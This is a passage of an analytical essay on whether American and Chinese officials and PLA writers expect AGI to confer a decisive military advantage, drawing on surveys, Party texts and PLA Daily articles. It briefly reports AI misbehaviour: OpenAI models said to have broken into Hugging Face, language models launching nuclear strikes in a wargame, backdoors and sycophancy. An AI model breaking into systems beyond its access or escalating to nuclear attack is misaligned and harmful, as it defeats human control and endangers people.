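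A better survey would ask directly how likely it is that a country with a one-year lead in AGI could disarm a nuclear-armed rival or force it to give up something vital. Separate questions about a non-nuclear rival and a war over Taiwan would show whether respondents meant the same thing by "decisive".

The existing answers support claim one, since only 2 percent of respondents saw no significant opportunities for AI to make the US military more effective. Respondents' concern about technological superiority supports claim two. Claim three is harder to judge, because respondents could value a lead without thinking it mattered who reached AGI first.

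### Does the establishment "feel the AGI"?

Respondents said more about AGI itself in their written comments. One complained that the national security enterprise "does not yet feel the AGI", borrowing a slogan from AI researchers who think AGI is near. The same person expected capabilities to advance very rapidly over the next couple of years. Another wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, almost all respondents agreed that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI progress.

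These comments are partly evidence about people who didn't take the survey. Respondents worked on AI far more than most of their colleagues, and they said those colleagues didn't expect much to change soon. If the respondents were right, belief in claims four and five is rarer in the wider establishment than in the survey. They could have been wrong, since specialists in any subject tend to think that others neglect it.

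Other respondents rejected the idea. One did not consider AGI and ASI "useful constructs to inform policy". Another thought the country could improve its military capabilities without deciding how likely AGI was. Several suspected companies of bending the definitions to attract investment, much as Mueller does. One thought people were "vastly overestimating the gains" from current AI while underestimating its risks. Another, however, considered AGI inevitable and expected superintelligence to follow quickly.

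When respondents wrote about what would help the armed forces, they mostly discussed people, data and procurement. One expected the military with the "highest learning rate" to do best, even if its AI was slightly worse. Mitre similarly advises that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. Some respondents preferred information sharing between government and industry to a "Manhattan Project", which they worried would leave the government dependent on a few companies.

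One comment used the word "decisive" to describe a competition over whose models become the standard in other countries' governments, armed forces and businesses. This resembles the contest over "ecosystems" in Trump's Action Plan more than a race to build a superweapon. A vocal minority saw American primacy as the real opportunity, but the report doesn't specify how many held this view or whether they meant primacy over a nuclear-armed China.

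### Other surveys of officers and experts

Serving officers have told researchers more about whether they trust AI than about how it would affect the balance of power. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an experiment with senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which varied the features of an AI system used in strategic decisions to see which affected their trust. The officers trusted AI more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, remained partly under human control and was subject to international oversight. The finding on human control is consistent with the IST survey, in which 96 percent of respondents wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. But Lushenko collected his data in October 2023, when AI was much weaker, and did not ask about AGI.

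The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts who would have the most advanced AI by 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* that the experts "disagreed on almost everything" except that nobody was prepared to govern such systems. If experts can't agree on who will have the best AI, they are unlikely to agree that one country will take a permanent lead.

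A survey by the Atlantic Council, another think tank, allows a stronger inference. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a poll of 447 strategists and forecasters from November and December 2025. The survey defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across any task, and 58 percent of respondents expected it by 2036. Yet only 7 percent expected the United States to be the world's dominant power by then, and 4 percent China. About nine in ten expected a world with two or more centres of power.

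Even if all 11 percent who expected American or Chinese dominance also expected AGI, another 47 percent expected AGI but not dominance by either country. So at least four in five of the people who expected AGI by 2036 did not expect it to have made either country dominant by then. Some may have expected AGI to arrive in 2035, too late to change much by 2036, or expected both countries to reach it at the same time. Others may not have connected the two questions. But if many of them had thought that the first country to reach AGI would soon be too powerful to challenge, the number who expected a dominant power should have been higher.

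The same survey illustrates the difference between superiority and a decisive advantage. Nearly three-quarters of respondents expected the United States to be the leading military power in 2036, and 70 percent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within the decade. At least two in five must have expected both, so they evidently thought that China might fight a stronger United States.

These respondents are further from power than IST's. Only some worked in government, and about half were American. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) lists 231 U.S. citizens and one Chinese citizen.

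## What do China's leaders mean when they speak of general AI?

The American surveys provide almost no information about what China's leaders expect from AGI, so outsiders have to read the speeches, plans and meeting summaries that the Communist Party chooses to publish. Much of the argument about those texts is over the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI".

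### One phrase with two meanings

*Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* is an ordinary word for "general" or "all-purpose". On the weak reading, *tongyong rengong zhineng* means AI that can do many kinds of work, as today's chatbots already can, unlike *zhuanyong* (专用, "specialised") AI that only recognises faces or plays Go. On the strong reading, it means AI that matches people at nearly everything.

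William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), think people make too much of this distinction. In an interview with Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat, they said that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese phrase as a name for AGI, a term his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

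This is good evidence of what Chinese specialists usually mean, but weaker evidence of what the Party's leaders mean, because politicians borrow technical terms and use them loosely, as Trump did with "Super Intelligence". The best test is to substitute each reading into a leader's sentence and see which would have made sense at the time.

### The leadership texts from 2017 to March 2026

The New Generation AI Development Plan, published in July 2017 by the State Council, China's cabinet, mentions general AI once, in a call for research on "data-driven" mathematical models and theories of general AI (数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论). Kyle Chan, a Brookings analyst, treats this as a passing mention in *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan 2026), an issue of his newsletter High Capacity. The wording could refer to either general-purpose AI or AGI. Most AI systems in 2017 did one job each, so both were still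 subjects for theorists. The plan set dates for breakthroughs in AI theory more broadly, but gave general AI no deadline of its own.

In October 2018 Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the two dozen or so people who run the Party. At these sessions an expert lectures, Xi gives instructions and state media publish a summary. Xinhua's July 2026 review of Xi's statements on AI quotes him calling AI a strategic lever for winning "the initiative" (主动权) in global technological competition. This is a version of claim two, since a country that has the initiative can lose it. In the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025), Matthew Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general AI) in the 2018 speech. But he thinks the speech presupposed a wish for AGI, because Xi urged scientists into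 the "uncharted zones" of the field.

At a meeting on the economy in April 2023, the month after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, then explained the phrase by contrasting it with specialised AI, which Chan takes as support for the weak reading. But the passage he quotes also calls it "strong AI" (强人工智能) and describes a system that generalises as people do and solves new problems creatively.

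That description sounds like AGI, but the newspaper's example was more modest: a system that combines text, images and speech, and applies what it knows to an unfamiliar task. The best models of 2023 could already do some of this, so the writer may have been describing large language models rather grandly. The weak reading fits the Politburo's own sentence better, because leaders had an obvious reason to want Chinese equivalents of GPT-4. That reading isn't certain, though, and Johnson could have used the meeting to support his case, but his article doesn't mention it.

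Xi led another Politburo session on AI in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1. Johnson emphasizes one phrase from it, 占领先机、赢得优势, which he translates as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Nothing in the Chinese means "decisive". *Xianji* (先机) is an opportunity that someone takes before others do, so "get in early and gain an advantage" would be closer. Johnson uses a milder translation later in the article.

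Xi's statement was closer to claim three, though an English reader could easily take the word "decisive" as evidence for claim four. He was also talking about an advantage in AI, as Trump was in his June 2026 memorandum, and it was Trump who called the advantage decisive and enduring. Xi did not mention AGI, according to Chan. He did tell officials to "stress application" (突出应用导向), which Johnson doesn't quote.

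The State Council followed in August 2025 with its "AI+" plan, which aims to put AI into science, industry, consumption, public services and government. It calls for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and for China to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035. Chan finds no direct reference to AGI in the plan, but Johnson writes of "AGI-adjacent capabilities" and argues that the State Council has in effect made "applied AGI" a national benchmark.

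But the adoption targets measure how widely people use AI, not how capable it is. China could meet them if nearly every company were using a 2025 customer service agent in 2030, without coming any closer to AGI. Johnson makes a similar leap when he concludes from a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry that AGI had become part of the "operating system" of industrial strategy. Officials at the meeting planned for "general large models and industry-specific large models" (通用大模型和行业专用大模型), where *tongyong* ("general") only distinguishes an all-round model from one built for a particular industry, such as steelmaking.

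China's five-year plan of March 2026 encourages work on AI agents, robots and swarms, and then calls for the country to "explore" development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng* (探索通用人工智能发展路径). In DigiChina's forum on the plan, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, prefers to translate the term as "general-purpose AI", while Paul Triolo of the Asia Society translates it as "artificial general intelligence".

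Triolo's translation makes more sense. Chinese companies had been giving away capable general-purpose models for more than a year, so it would have been strange to tell researchers to look for a path to them. But "explore" is a cautious verb, suited to something that may be far off or may not work. Another contributor, Martin Chorzempa, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one, and this phrase is the only mention that comes close to AGI. The government's work report for 2026, which sets priorities for one year, doesn't mention AGI. Costigan infers that Beijing considers AGI worth pursuing but not urgent.

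*China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* is a discussion on the forum LessWrong about what this half-sentence means. The original poster at first thought the brief mention showed that the drafters didn't understand AGI. After another participant argued for the translation "general-purpose artificial intelligence", the poster added that five-year plans usually affect which provincial leaders get promoted, so even half a sentence can direct state money.

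### Is AGI central to Beijing's strategy?

Johnson's best evidence comes from below the top leadership. In 2020, with support from Beijing's city government and two national ministries, Song-Chun Zhu founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a human. In 2023 the city promised to explore new paths to general AI through robots and brain-inspired systems. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024, and Shanghai announced a programme covering five branches of AGI research in 2025. "General-purpose AI" is a poor translation when an institute is trying to reproduce human cognition, so some parts of the Chinese state clearly do fund AGI research in the strong sense. The five-year plan, published five months after Johnson's article, supports his view that the goal was moving from local to national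 policy.

Other items on his list are weaker evidence. In December 2023 more than 120 companies entered a "general AI" competition in Inner Mongolia, and over 300 teams entered one in Anhui province, but both were for applications of AI. Chan notes that local policies using the phrase mostly offer the usual support for computing power, data and models. Once the Politburo had endorsed *tongyong rengong zhineng*, local officials seeking funding had good reason to use the phrase, whatever they thought it meant.

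Chan offers three explanations for Beijing's apparent lack of interest in a race. Chinese policymakers are unsure how fast AI will progress and whether current methods can lead to AGI. They don't think the first country to reach AGI takes everything. And they see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, whose benefits go to whoever uses it well.

The last of these has plenty of official support. In a June 2026 essay in *Hongqi Wengao*, a Party theory magazine, Yang Jianlei described AI as a "general-purpose technology" (通用目的技术) and a new tool of production, with no mind or will of its own. Yang warned that mystifying AI could lead to strategic misjudgement.

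Chan's second explanation matters most for claim four, but it has the least support. He quotes Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who said that Chinese teams can quickly copy and sometimes outdo others once someone has shown that a technical path works. He also quotes the computer scientist Yang Qiang, who observed that the internet began in America but China soon caught up and led in consumer applications. If leaders agreed with them, they would be unlikely to expect an American lead in AGI to be permanent. But neither man makes policy. Johnson argues the other way but has the same problem, because he uses a statement by Alibaba's chief executive, that AGI is a certainty, to show what the Party-state thinks. Neither Chan nor Johnson quotes a Chinese leader on what would happen to the country that reached AGI second.

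The two also disagree less than their headlines suggest. Chan himself lists several of the state-backed AGI institutes. Johnson argues that research and adoption support each other, and does not say that Beijing has chosen AGI over practical applications. Even if Johnson were right about every document, he would have shown that Beijing wants AGI for modernisation, technological independence and influence abroad, none of which requires a belief that AGI would disarm the United States.

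Hannas and Chang agree with Johnson that China seriously wants AGI. They told Kuo that both countries had "the same endgame" in mind, but that China's approach differs in major ways. According to CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, one difference is that China exposes AI to real-world problems, which supports its progress towards general AI. A robot working in a factory may learn things about friction, breakage and people that a language model can't get from text. If so, the AI+ plan could be a route to AGI as well as a way to sell more software, and Chan's evidence that Beijing cares about adoption would reveal much less about whether it also cares about AGI.

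In his essay, Yang Jianlei similarly wanted AI to leave the laboratory and learn from China's factories, so that China could avoid the Western habit of piling up computing power and electricity. He also admitted that China lacked advanced chips for training, so he may have been presenting as an advantage something China had to do anyway. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also attributes Chinese developers' different priorities to both such constraints and Beijing's policy.

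A government that expects several routes to AGI has less reason to panic when a rival leads on one of them, though it could still believe that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate.

Even people who clearly mean AGI may have different machines in mind. Zhu, who still runs the Beijing institute, calls a simulated child named Tong Tong the first AGI agent. She started with toys on a desktop and now lives in a virtual town, where she helps with chores and investigates small mysteries, according to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*. An official who approves Zhu's budget is supporting AGI research but may not be thinking of Mitre's million expert programmers. Even if Hannas and Chang are right to translate the phrase as "AGI", we still wouldn't know what the official expects AGI to do.

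### Why founders talk about AGI and officials rarely do

Founders of Chinese AI companies are much clearer about what they mean. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI", using the English acronym. Yang Zhilin told an interviewer that he named his company Moonshot because reaching AGI was his moonshot. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu, said the company's original purpose was to find out what AGI is. In the autumn of 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, gave a talk about AI that would reach human level, improve itself and become superintelligent. He explained each stage, so his meaning does not depend on how his terms are translated.

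These founders have reasons to talk like this even if they privately doubt it. They need investors, and they compete for researchers with American companies that promise AGI. Zhu, who wants attention for his own approach, said that most people at companies who talk about AGI haven't researched it deeply and use the term to raise money. Geopolitechs adds that people within a single Chinese company often disagree about what AGI means, so a founder's statement may not represent the company's view.

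Officials take a bigger risk by using the term, because people lower down may treat a leader's words as orders. Kendra Schaefer, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, describes how local governments rushed to build data centres to meet national targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them. If Xi announced a national race to AGI, dozens of provinces and cities might each start their own programme. Costigan thinks companies already take their cues from the Party's slogans, and the current message is to upgrade industry and use scarce computing power well. The leadership also has little to gain from telling workers that machines will soon match them at every job.

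Officials might also be quiet because they are hiding something. Chan replies that a government trying to conceal its interest in AGI would probably stop founders from talking about it. He adds that some of Beijing's conduct, such as its support for open models, doesn't fit a secret push to build AGI. His point about founders is a good argument against Beijing hiding its interest in AGI, but a weaker one against a secret military project. Such a project could continue while Alibaba talked about superintelligence, and a sudden silence among founders would make foreign intelligence agencies suspicious.

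Chinese leaders have had the chance to hear the founders' views. Xi met Liang in 2025, and Premier Li Qiang invited Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, to a meeting early in 2026. We don't know whether either leader was convinced, just as we don't know whether Mitre's testimony convinced senators.

### Statements since July 2026

The advances of 2026 changed what Party publications say about danger more than what leaders say about power. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), given at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He called for it to be a "trusted tool" that always remains under human control, and none of his four proposals mentions AGI. He also said that AI should be a symphony and not a solo performance by one country. Because China is in second place, he might say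 this whatever he believed about the value of being first.

Xi went further in one question, asking how people should get along with machines "when machines begin to think" (当机器开始思考 in the Chinese text of the speech). That question would not apply to a technology like the steam engine. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, took his appearance at the conference as a sign that Beijing was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. That would support claim two, but Xi's proposals were about open innovation, safety, culture and global rules.

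Two weeks later the Politburo called for officials to carry out the AI+ plan "in depth" and develop an intelligent economy, Jiemian News reported. At a separate session on defence that afternoon, Xi asked for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technology", according to Xinhua, whose summary does not mention AGI. In August, Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, told the city's leaders to improve basic theory and foundation models and to spread AI through manufacturing and services. Yicai's report on his speech does not mention AGI either, although Shanghai had announced its AGI programme only 16 months earlier. If the year's advances had persuaded the leadership that a race to AGI would decide everything, Chen's speech would have been a natural place to hint at it.

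Party media do use *tongyong rengong zhineng* in the strong sense when they discuss risk. In a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, Zhong Yan (2026) described how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Zhong also reported Elon Musk's warning that humans might lose control of AI once someone achieves *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The weak sense, general-purpose AI, would make no sense there, since millions of people already used it. Zhong treated loss of control as a real risk and blamed America's market-led approach.

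Chinese writers have a separate term for superintelligence, *chaoji rengong zhineng* (超级人工智能). In *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a discussion printed in People's Daily in January, a commentator contrasted it with general AI. The drafters of the five-year plan could therefore have written about superintelligence, but they didn't. Most of the Americans who expect a decisive advantage expect it from superintelligence.

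In September several American technology leaders called for slower AI development. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, China's Foreign Ministry saw no reason to pause and promised "open, inclusive" development for everyone's benefit. The ministry's position is hard to interpret, because a government that thought AGI would be decisive would refuse to pause while it was behind, but so would one that mainly wanted AI for its factories.

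Chen Yixin, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency as minister of state security, published an essay on AI's dangers on 13 September. According to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party rule* (2026), he warned that AI could be an immediate threat to the Party's hold on power and to political stability. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, says Beijing's worst fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart, long before any machine goes rogue. VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) found that Chinese officials were intent on having AI they could monitor and steer throughout the economy.

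Xi and Trump discussed AI at a summit in the United States later that month. Afterwards the Foreign Ministry said that China "respects" the American decision to call AI "Super Intelligence", as ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported. Chinese officials who use the word "superintelligence" in future statements may therefore only be adopting the American term out of politeness.

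An article in *Qiushi* in November came closest to the American debate. *Trump on superintelligence* (Jacques Thibodeau, 2026) reports that it warned of an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), in which AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language he had seen about this risk in such an authoritative publication. The translation is uncertain here too, because some Chinese readers understand the phrase as a looser "burst" of intelligence. Readers also disagree about whether the article signals a change of policy or only the journal's own opinion.

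If *Qiushi* did mean an explosion, this leading Party journal has accepted that the rapid self-improvement Aschenbrenner relies on is possible. But it drew a different conclusion from his. It warned that everyone might lose control of AI, and it did not call for China to slow down.

Four days after the article appeared, and a day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting gives little further detail.

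Thibodeau's impression is that Chinese AI companies increasingly expect AGI but have not accepted the idea of superintelligence. If China's leaders think the same way, they could put AGI in a five-year plan and worry about losing control of it, yet still expect the country that builds it second to do perfectly well.

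## What do Chinese military writers expect from AGI?

China's political leaders have said almost nothing in public about how AGI would affect war. Two scholars at the country's National Defense University discussed this in a January 2025 article for PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They expected AGI to change war more than tanks or computer networks had. But most Chinese military writing on AI is about finding targets, moving data and helping officers make decisions, none of which requires AGI.

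### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA is preparing for what it calls "intelligentized warfare", in which AI is used throughout weapons, command and logistics. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026) describes this as the last of three steps that Xi Jinping set out in 2020. "Mechanization" means having enough modern ships, aircraft and vehicles. "Informatization" means connecting them so that they produce and share data. "Intelligentization" means using AI to manage that data and to automate some of the weapons. Xi wants a "world-class" force by the middle of the century.

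Commanders normally decide in advance which unit will attack which target. In PLA Daily on 23 January 2025, two officers from an air-defence brigade proposed that headquarters instead publish a live list of targets and that software assign each one to the weapon best placed to hit it, much as a taxi app assigns drivers. This would require good sensors and reliable radio links, but the software would not need to be good at any other task.

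Someone can believe firmly in intelligentized warfare without believing in AGI. Chai Shan, a Chinese military author, writes that air warfare will "ultimately and inevitably" become intelligentized, with AI systems directing groups of uncrewed aircraft, but he describes no point at which this change would be complete. An American air force institute that translated the text thinks it has "the imprimatur of orthodoxy", The Washington Times (2026) reported. Xi's instruction in July 2026 was to "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*).

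Chinese officers hope that AI will help them catch up with the United States. CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Party commands the armed forces. He called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, writes that AI offers both this opportunity and a first-mover advantage. These two ideas are in tension, because hoping to overtake the leader implies that the leader can lose its advantage.

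Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, describes a more ambitious strategy of using AI to create "a new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries. Her idea resembles Aschenbrenner's account of the Gulf War, but she does not claim that the gap would make American nuclear weapons useless.

### An article on page seven

Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng published "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI" on 21 January 2025. Both work at the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations. The university answers directly to the Central Military Commission and trains the PLA's most senior commanders.

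Hu is well known in the PLA. He was a major general and the chief designer of its first large-scale computer wargaming system. Xi personally signed an order awarding him a merit citation. By 2020, users of the PLA's education platform had played his audio course on the science of war more than 33 million times. Some officers who might one day brief Xi on AGI have probably listened to it.

Rong and Hu's article ran on page seven of PLA Daily, in a forum section, as part of a long-running column on intelligentized warfare. Editors check such articles against military and Party positions, so someone with authority considered it acceptable, but publication did not make it an order or a statement of doctrine. The same column carried the taxi-app proposal two days later, which did not mean that the PLA had adopted it. A few weeks before Rong and Hu's article, PLA Daily had also printed a warning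 that AI lacks self-awareness and must remain a tool under human judgment, according to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025).

The translation problem that affects the leadership's statements is smaller here. Rong and Hu give the Chinese phrase for general AI once and then use the English letters "AGI", which an editor's note describes as human-level intelligence. However, they also call large language models "a representative form of AGI", so some of what they say about AGI may be about systems that already existed in 2025.

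### Faster science and a reason to strike first

Rong and Hu reject the view, which they say many people hold, that large AI models are merely "enabling", meaning that they improve existing weapons but can't cause a military revolution. On this view, AI could disappoint as cyberweapons did after many countries expected too much of them.

Rong and Hu reply that AGI is "entirely different". They expect it to react faster than people and know far more, but they think its effect on science matters more. By speeding up research, it would produce new military capabilities as well as better versions of the old ones. Aschenbrenner and the Los Alamos scientists rely on the same mechanism. Rong and Hu don't estimate how much faster research would go or consider how long factories would take to build the results.

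Rong and Hu also expect AGI to favour the attacker, because swarms of fast autonomous weapons would be hard to stop. "The optimal defensive strategy becomes striking first", they write, and this would increase the risk of war. Suppose two countries each have a drone swarm that could destroy the other's before it takes off. In a crisis, each would be afraid to wait, even if neither wanted a war. Rong and Hu are concerned with two sides that already have such weapons, and don't discuss bombing a rival's data centres to stop it from getting AGI.

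Rong and Hu come closest to claim four, that the first country's advantage would be decisive and lasting, when they discuss unequal opponents. They suggest that the weaker side "may have no opportunity to act at all", and they ask whether a simulation could settle a war before it began. But they also write that AGI is easier to use than nuclear, biological or chemical technology and especially likely to spread. They expect it to make cheap weapons available and start a new arms race, and they wonder whether small, weak countries might benefit. If AGI spread that easily, the first country to have it would not keep its advantage for long. Rong and Hu don't try to reconcile the two predictions.

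Rong and Hu write in their conclusion that AGI will disrupt the concept of war far more than mechanization or informatization did. They say the first tasks are to learn how to work with AGI and to guard against an adversary's "AGI surprise strike". The Chinese word, *tuxi* (突袭), means a sudden attack, so their worry goes beyond a rival announcing a breakthrough. Mitre gave the American government similar advice. A cautious planner who thought such an attack was possible, but not necessarily likely, would accept this advice. Rong and Hu also give no date for AGI, so they don't commit themselves to claim five.

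### Their doubts

Much of the article is about AGI's possible limitations. Rong and Hu cite the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who argued that wars begin when countries misjudge each other's strength or will. They accept that AGI could prevent some of these mistakes, which might mean fewer wars. But they expect a new "artificial intelligence fog", because nobody has experience of using AGI in war or can see exactly how it reaches its conclusions. They also think leaders might trust AGI's predictions too much and take desperate gambles.

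They are just as unsure about deterrence. An enemy would fear AGI-driven weapons much less if people kept control over when they fire, but giving AGI that control would let a machine decide who lived and died. They point to a research wargame in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even when the researchers had given them a neutral role. They add that countries could easily overestimate an enemy's AGI, because nobody knows how to assess it.

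Rong and Hu also doubt that people could control something more intelligent than themselves, and they quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, on this point. They write that AI must stay under human control and be "aligned" with human values. They also write that war would keep its essential nature even if machines did all the fighting, because its purpose would still be to make the enemy submit.

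The article doesn't address whether AGI could find and destroy a great power's nuclear weapons, the question on which Fearon and Aschenbrenner disagree. Rong and Hu discuss nuclear deterrence only as a comparison. Hu designed wargames for a nuclear-armed military, so he must know how important the question is. He may have thought it too sensitive for a newspaper.

PLA Daily also printed an afterword by an editor, Ye Chaoyang, who was more sceptical about timing. Ye wrote that whenever people think they have covered 90 percent of the distance to general AI, they look back and find they have barely passed 10 percent.

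The article's English translator found no follow-up to it. Over the next year or so, Chinese military writers turned to practical matters, such as how to use DeepSeek's models and how to connect AI to sensors and command networks.

### What Chinese military researchers usually write about

Larger samples suggest that Rong and Hu's subject was unusual. Wang and colleagues, who work at a RAND centre on the geopolitics of AGI, reviewed more than 100 articles and news items published between January 2024 and July 2025. They used PLA Daily, state television, statements by senior officers, and 16 journals that PLA institutions run or PLA researchers often publish in. They could get only the abstracts of some journal articles.

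Most of the research Wang and colleagues found was about the "kill chain", the steps from spotting a target to hitting it. Researchers were training AI to find small drones, classify enemy radars, and tell an attack drone from a decoy. Many worked on swarms. In January 2026, state television reported that one person could control more than 200 drones in tests. But in the 19 months they reviewed, Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussions of using AI to speed up command decisions or coordinate many machines. The concrete examples of AI in use came mainly from logistics and training.

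A shortage of data is one obstacle. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its engineers have few recordings of real combat, and underwater data are especially scarce. The engineers propose generating synthetic data or designing algorithms that learn from small samples. AGI might need fewer examples, as people do, but the engineers want solutions that work with existing AI.

The PLA also worries that some of its officers can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises, failings it calls the "five incapables". AI that recommends a plan could help such officers, but only if they can tell when the plan is bad. One PLA Daily writer compared AI to a violin, whose quality matters less than the player's skill.

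Many of the concerns in these articles are also practical. Researchers fear hidden backdoors, invented facts, and "information cocoons" in which officers see only what the AI selects for them. Two professors at the PLA's Army Engineering University worry that an enemy might attack the computing centres and power plants that military AI depends on. Wang and colleagues found little about escalation or about AI acting outside human control, though Rong and Hu discuss both. Wang and colleagues suggest that PLA researchers may not be interested in these dangers, may write about them only in secret journals, or may leave them to civilians.

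The review is much better evidence of what researchers were working on than of what strategists expected. Most of the 16 journals it covers publish engineering research, such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Pattern Recognition and Artificial Intelligence*. A missile engineer who believed that AGI would decide the next war would have no reason to say so in a paper on guidance algorithms. The review does not cover *China Military Science*, a leading Chinese journal on defence.

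An earlier study, Takagi's *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), partly fills this gap. It reviewed about 370 articles from PLA Daily, a newspaper that publishes plenty of strategy. The articles' writers expected AI to transform command decisions, unmanned weapons, battlefield awareness and psychological operations, though they also worried about malfunctions and biased data. Their expectations are an ambitious version of claim one, but the PLA could achieve most of what they describe without AI that matches people at everything.

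### What the PLA tried to buy

The PLA's requests to suppliers are stronger evidence than articles, because it expects to pay for what it requests. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They identified these in a larger set of documents using keywords and a language model, and read many of the requests by hand, focusing on command, communications, cyber operations, sensing and targeting.

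The PLA asked for software to recognise submarines by their sound, track satellites, and control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. One unit wanted a library of faked video, audio and text in at least ten languages. Another wanted "large foundation models" to work together on video, speech and text from news and government sources. Several wanted to predict political events. Many budgets were small and deadlines were often only three to six months, which suggests to Probasco and colleagues that the PLA was trying many ideas and expected some to fail.

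A military would not order AGI through a small six-month contract, so its absence from these requests is weak evidence of what the PLA expects from it. The collection contains no classified documents or requests for major weapons systems, and it ends just before DeepSeek released R1. Whatever else the PLA was planning in secret, the requests show that it was spending on tools it could use soon, which supports claims one and two.

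The PLA probably made its requests about submarines to prepare for a war over Taiwan, in which it would need to track American ships and submarines. The requests could also be relevant to claim four, since the United States keeps many of its nuclear weapons on submarines.

Chinese analysts have the same fear about American AI. Yuan cites Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, who wrote in 2025 about how American military AI would affect the nuclear balance. In Yuan's account, the United States could use AI surveillance to find China's launchers on land and at sea and then destroy them with precise long-range strikes. AI could also improve American defences against any missiles that survived.

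Fearon's objections to a disarming strike would apply here too. But the Chinese argument doesn't depend on AGI, since better image recognition and data fusion might be enough for such a strike. A Chinese general could therefore fear a decisive American advantage in AI without ever mentioning AGI, and a search of Chinese texts for that term alone would miss this fear.

### Chinese military writing in 2026

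Searches in English and Chinese turn up no PLA article from 2026 about AGI or superintelligence, although *Qiushi*, a Party journal, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in November. The military articles that foreign reporters noticed were about AI that armed forces already use or could soon have.

In April PLA Daily called the American and Israeli campaign against Iran a "turning point" for AI in war and urged the PLA to adopt the technology faster, according to Liu in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*. In June the newspaper warned about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). A general who is sure that an enemy will surrender might ask such a model for its assessment and get his own view back in more persuasive language. Current models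 already have this problem, so an army would have good reason not to neglect it in favour of AGI.

In the summer, *China Military Science* published an article on AI by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who runs the Army Engineering University. According to a summary by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), Zhu wanted algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. He thought China could gain relatively large strategic advantages from fairly small investments, particularly in hypersonic weapons, anti-ship missiles and unmanned systems. That sounds like a plan to weaken a stronger opponent cheaply, almost the opposite of spending whatever it takes to reach AGI first.

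### What does the Central Military Commission believe?

PLA Daily belongs to the Central Military Commission, but its articles are an uncertain guide to what the commission's members think. *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles for set phrases about AI and command. The number of articles stating that a human commander keeps the final decision rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Lim argues that such repetition shows what position the institution has committed itself to, but not what officers privately believe.

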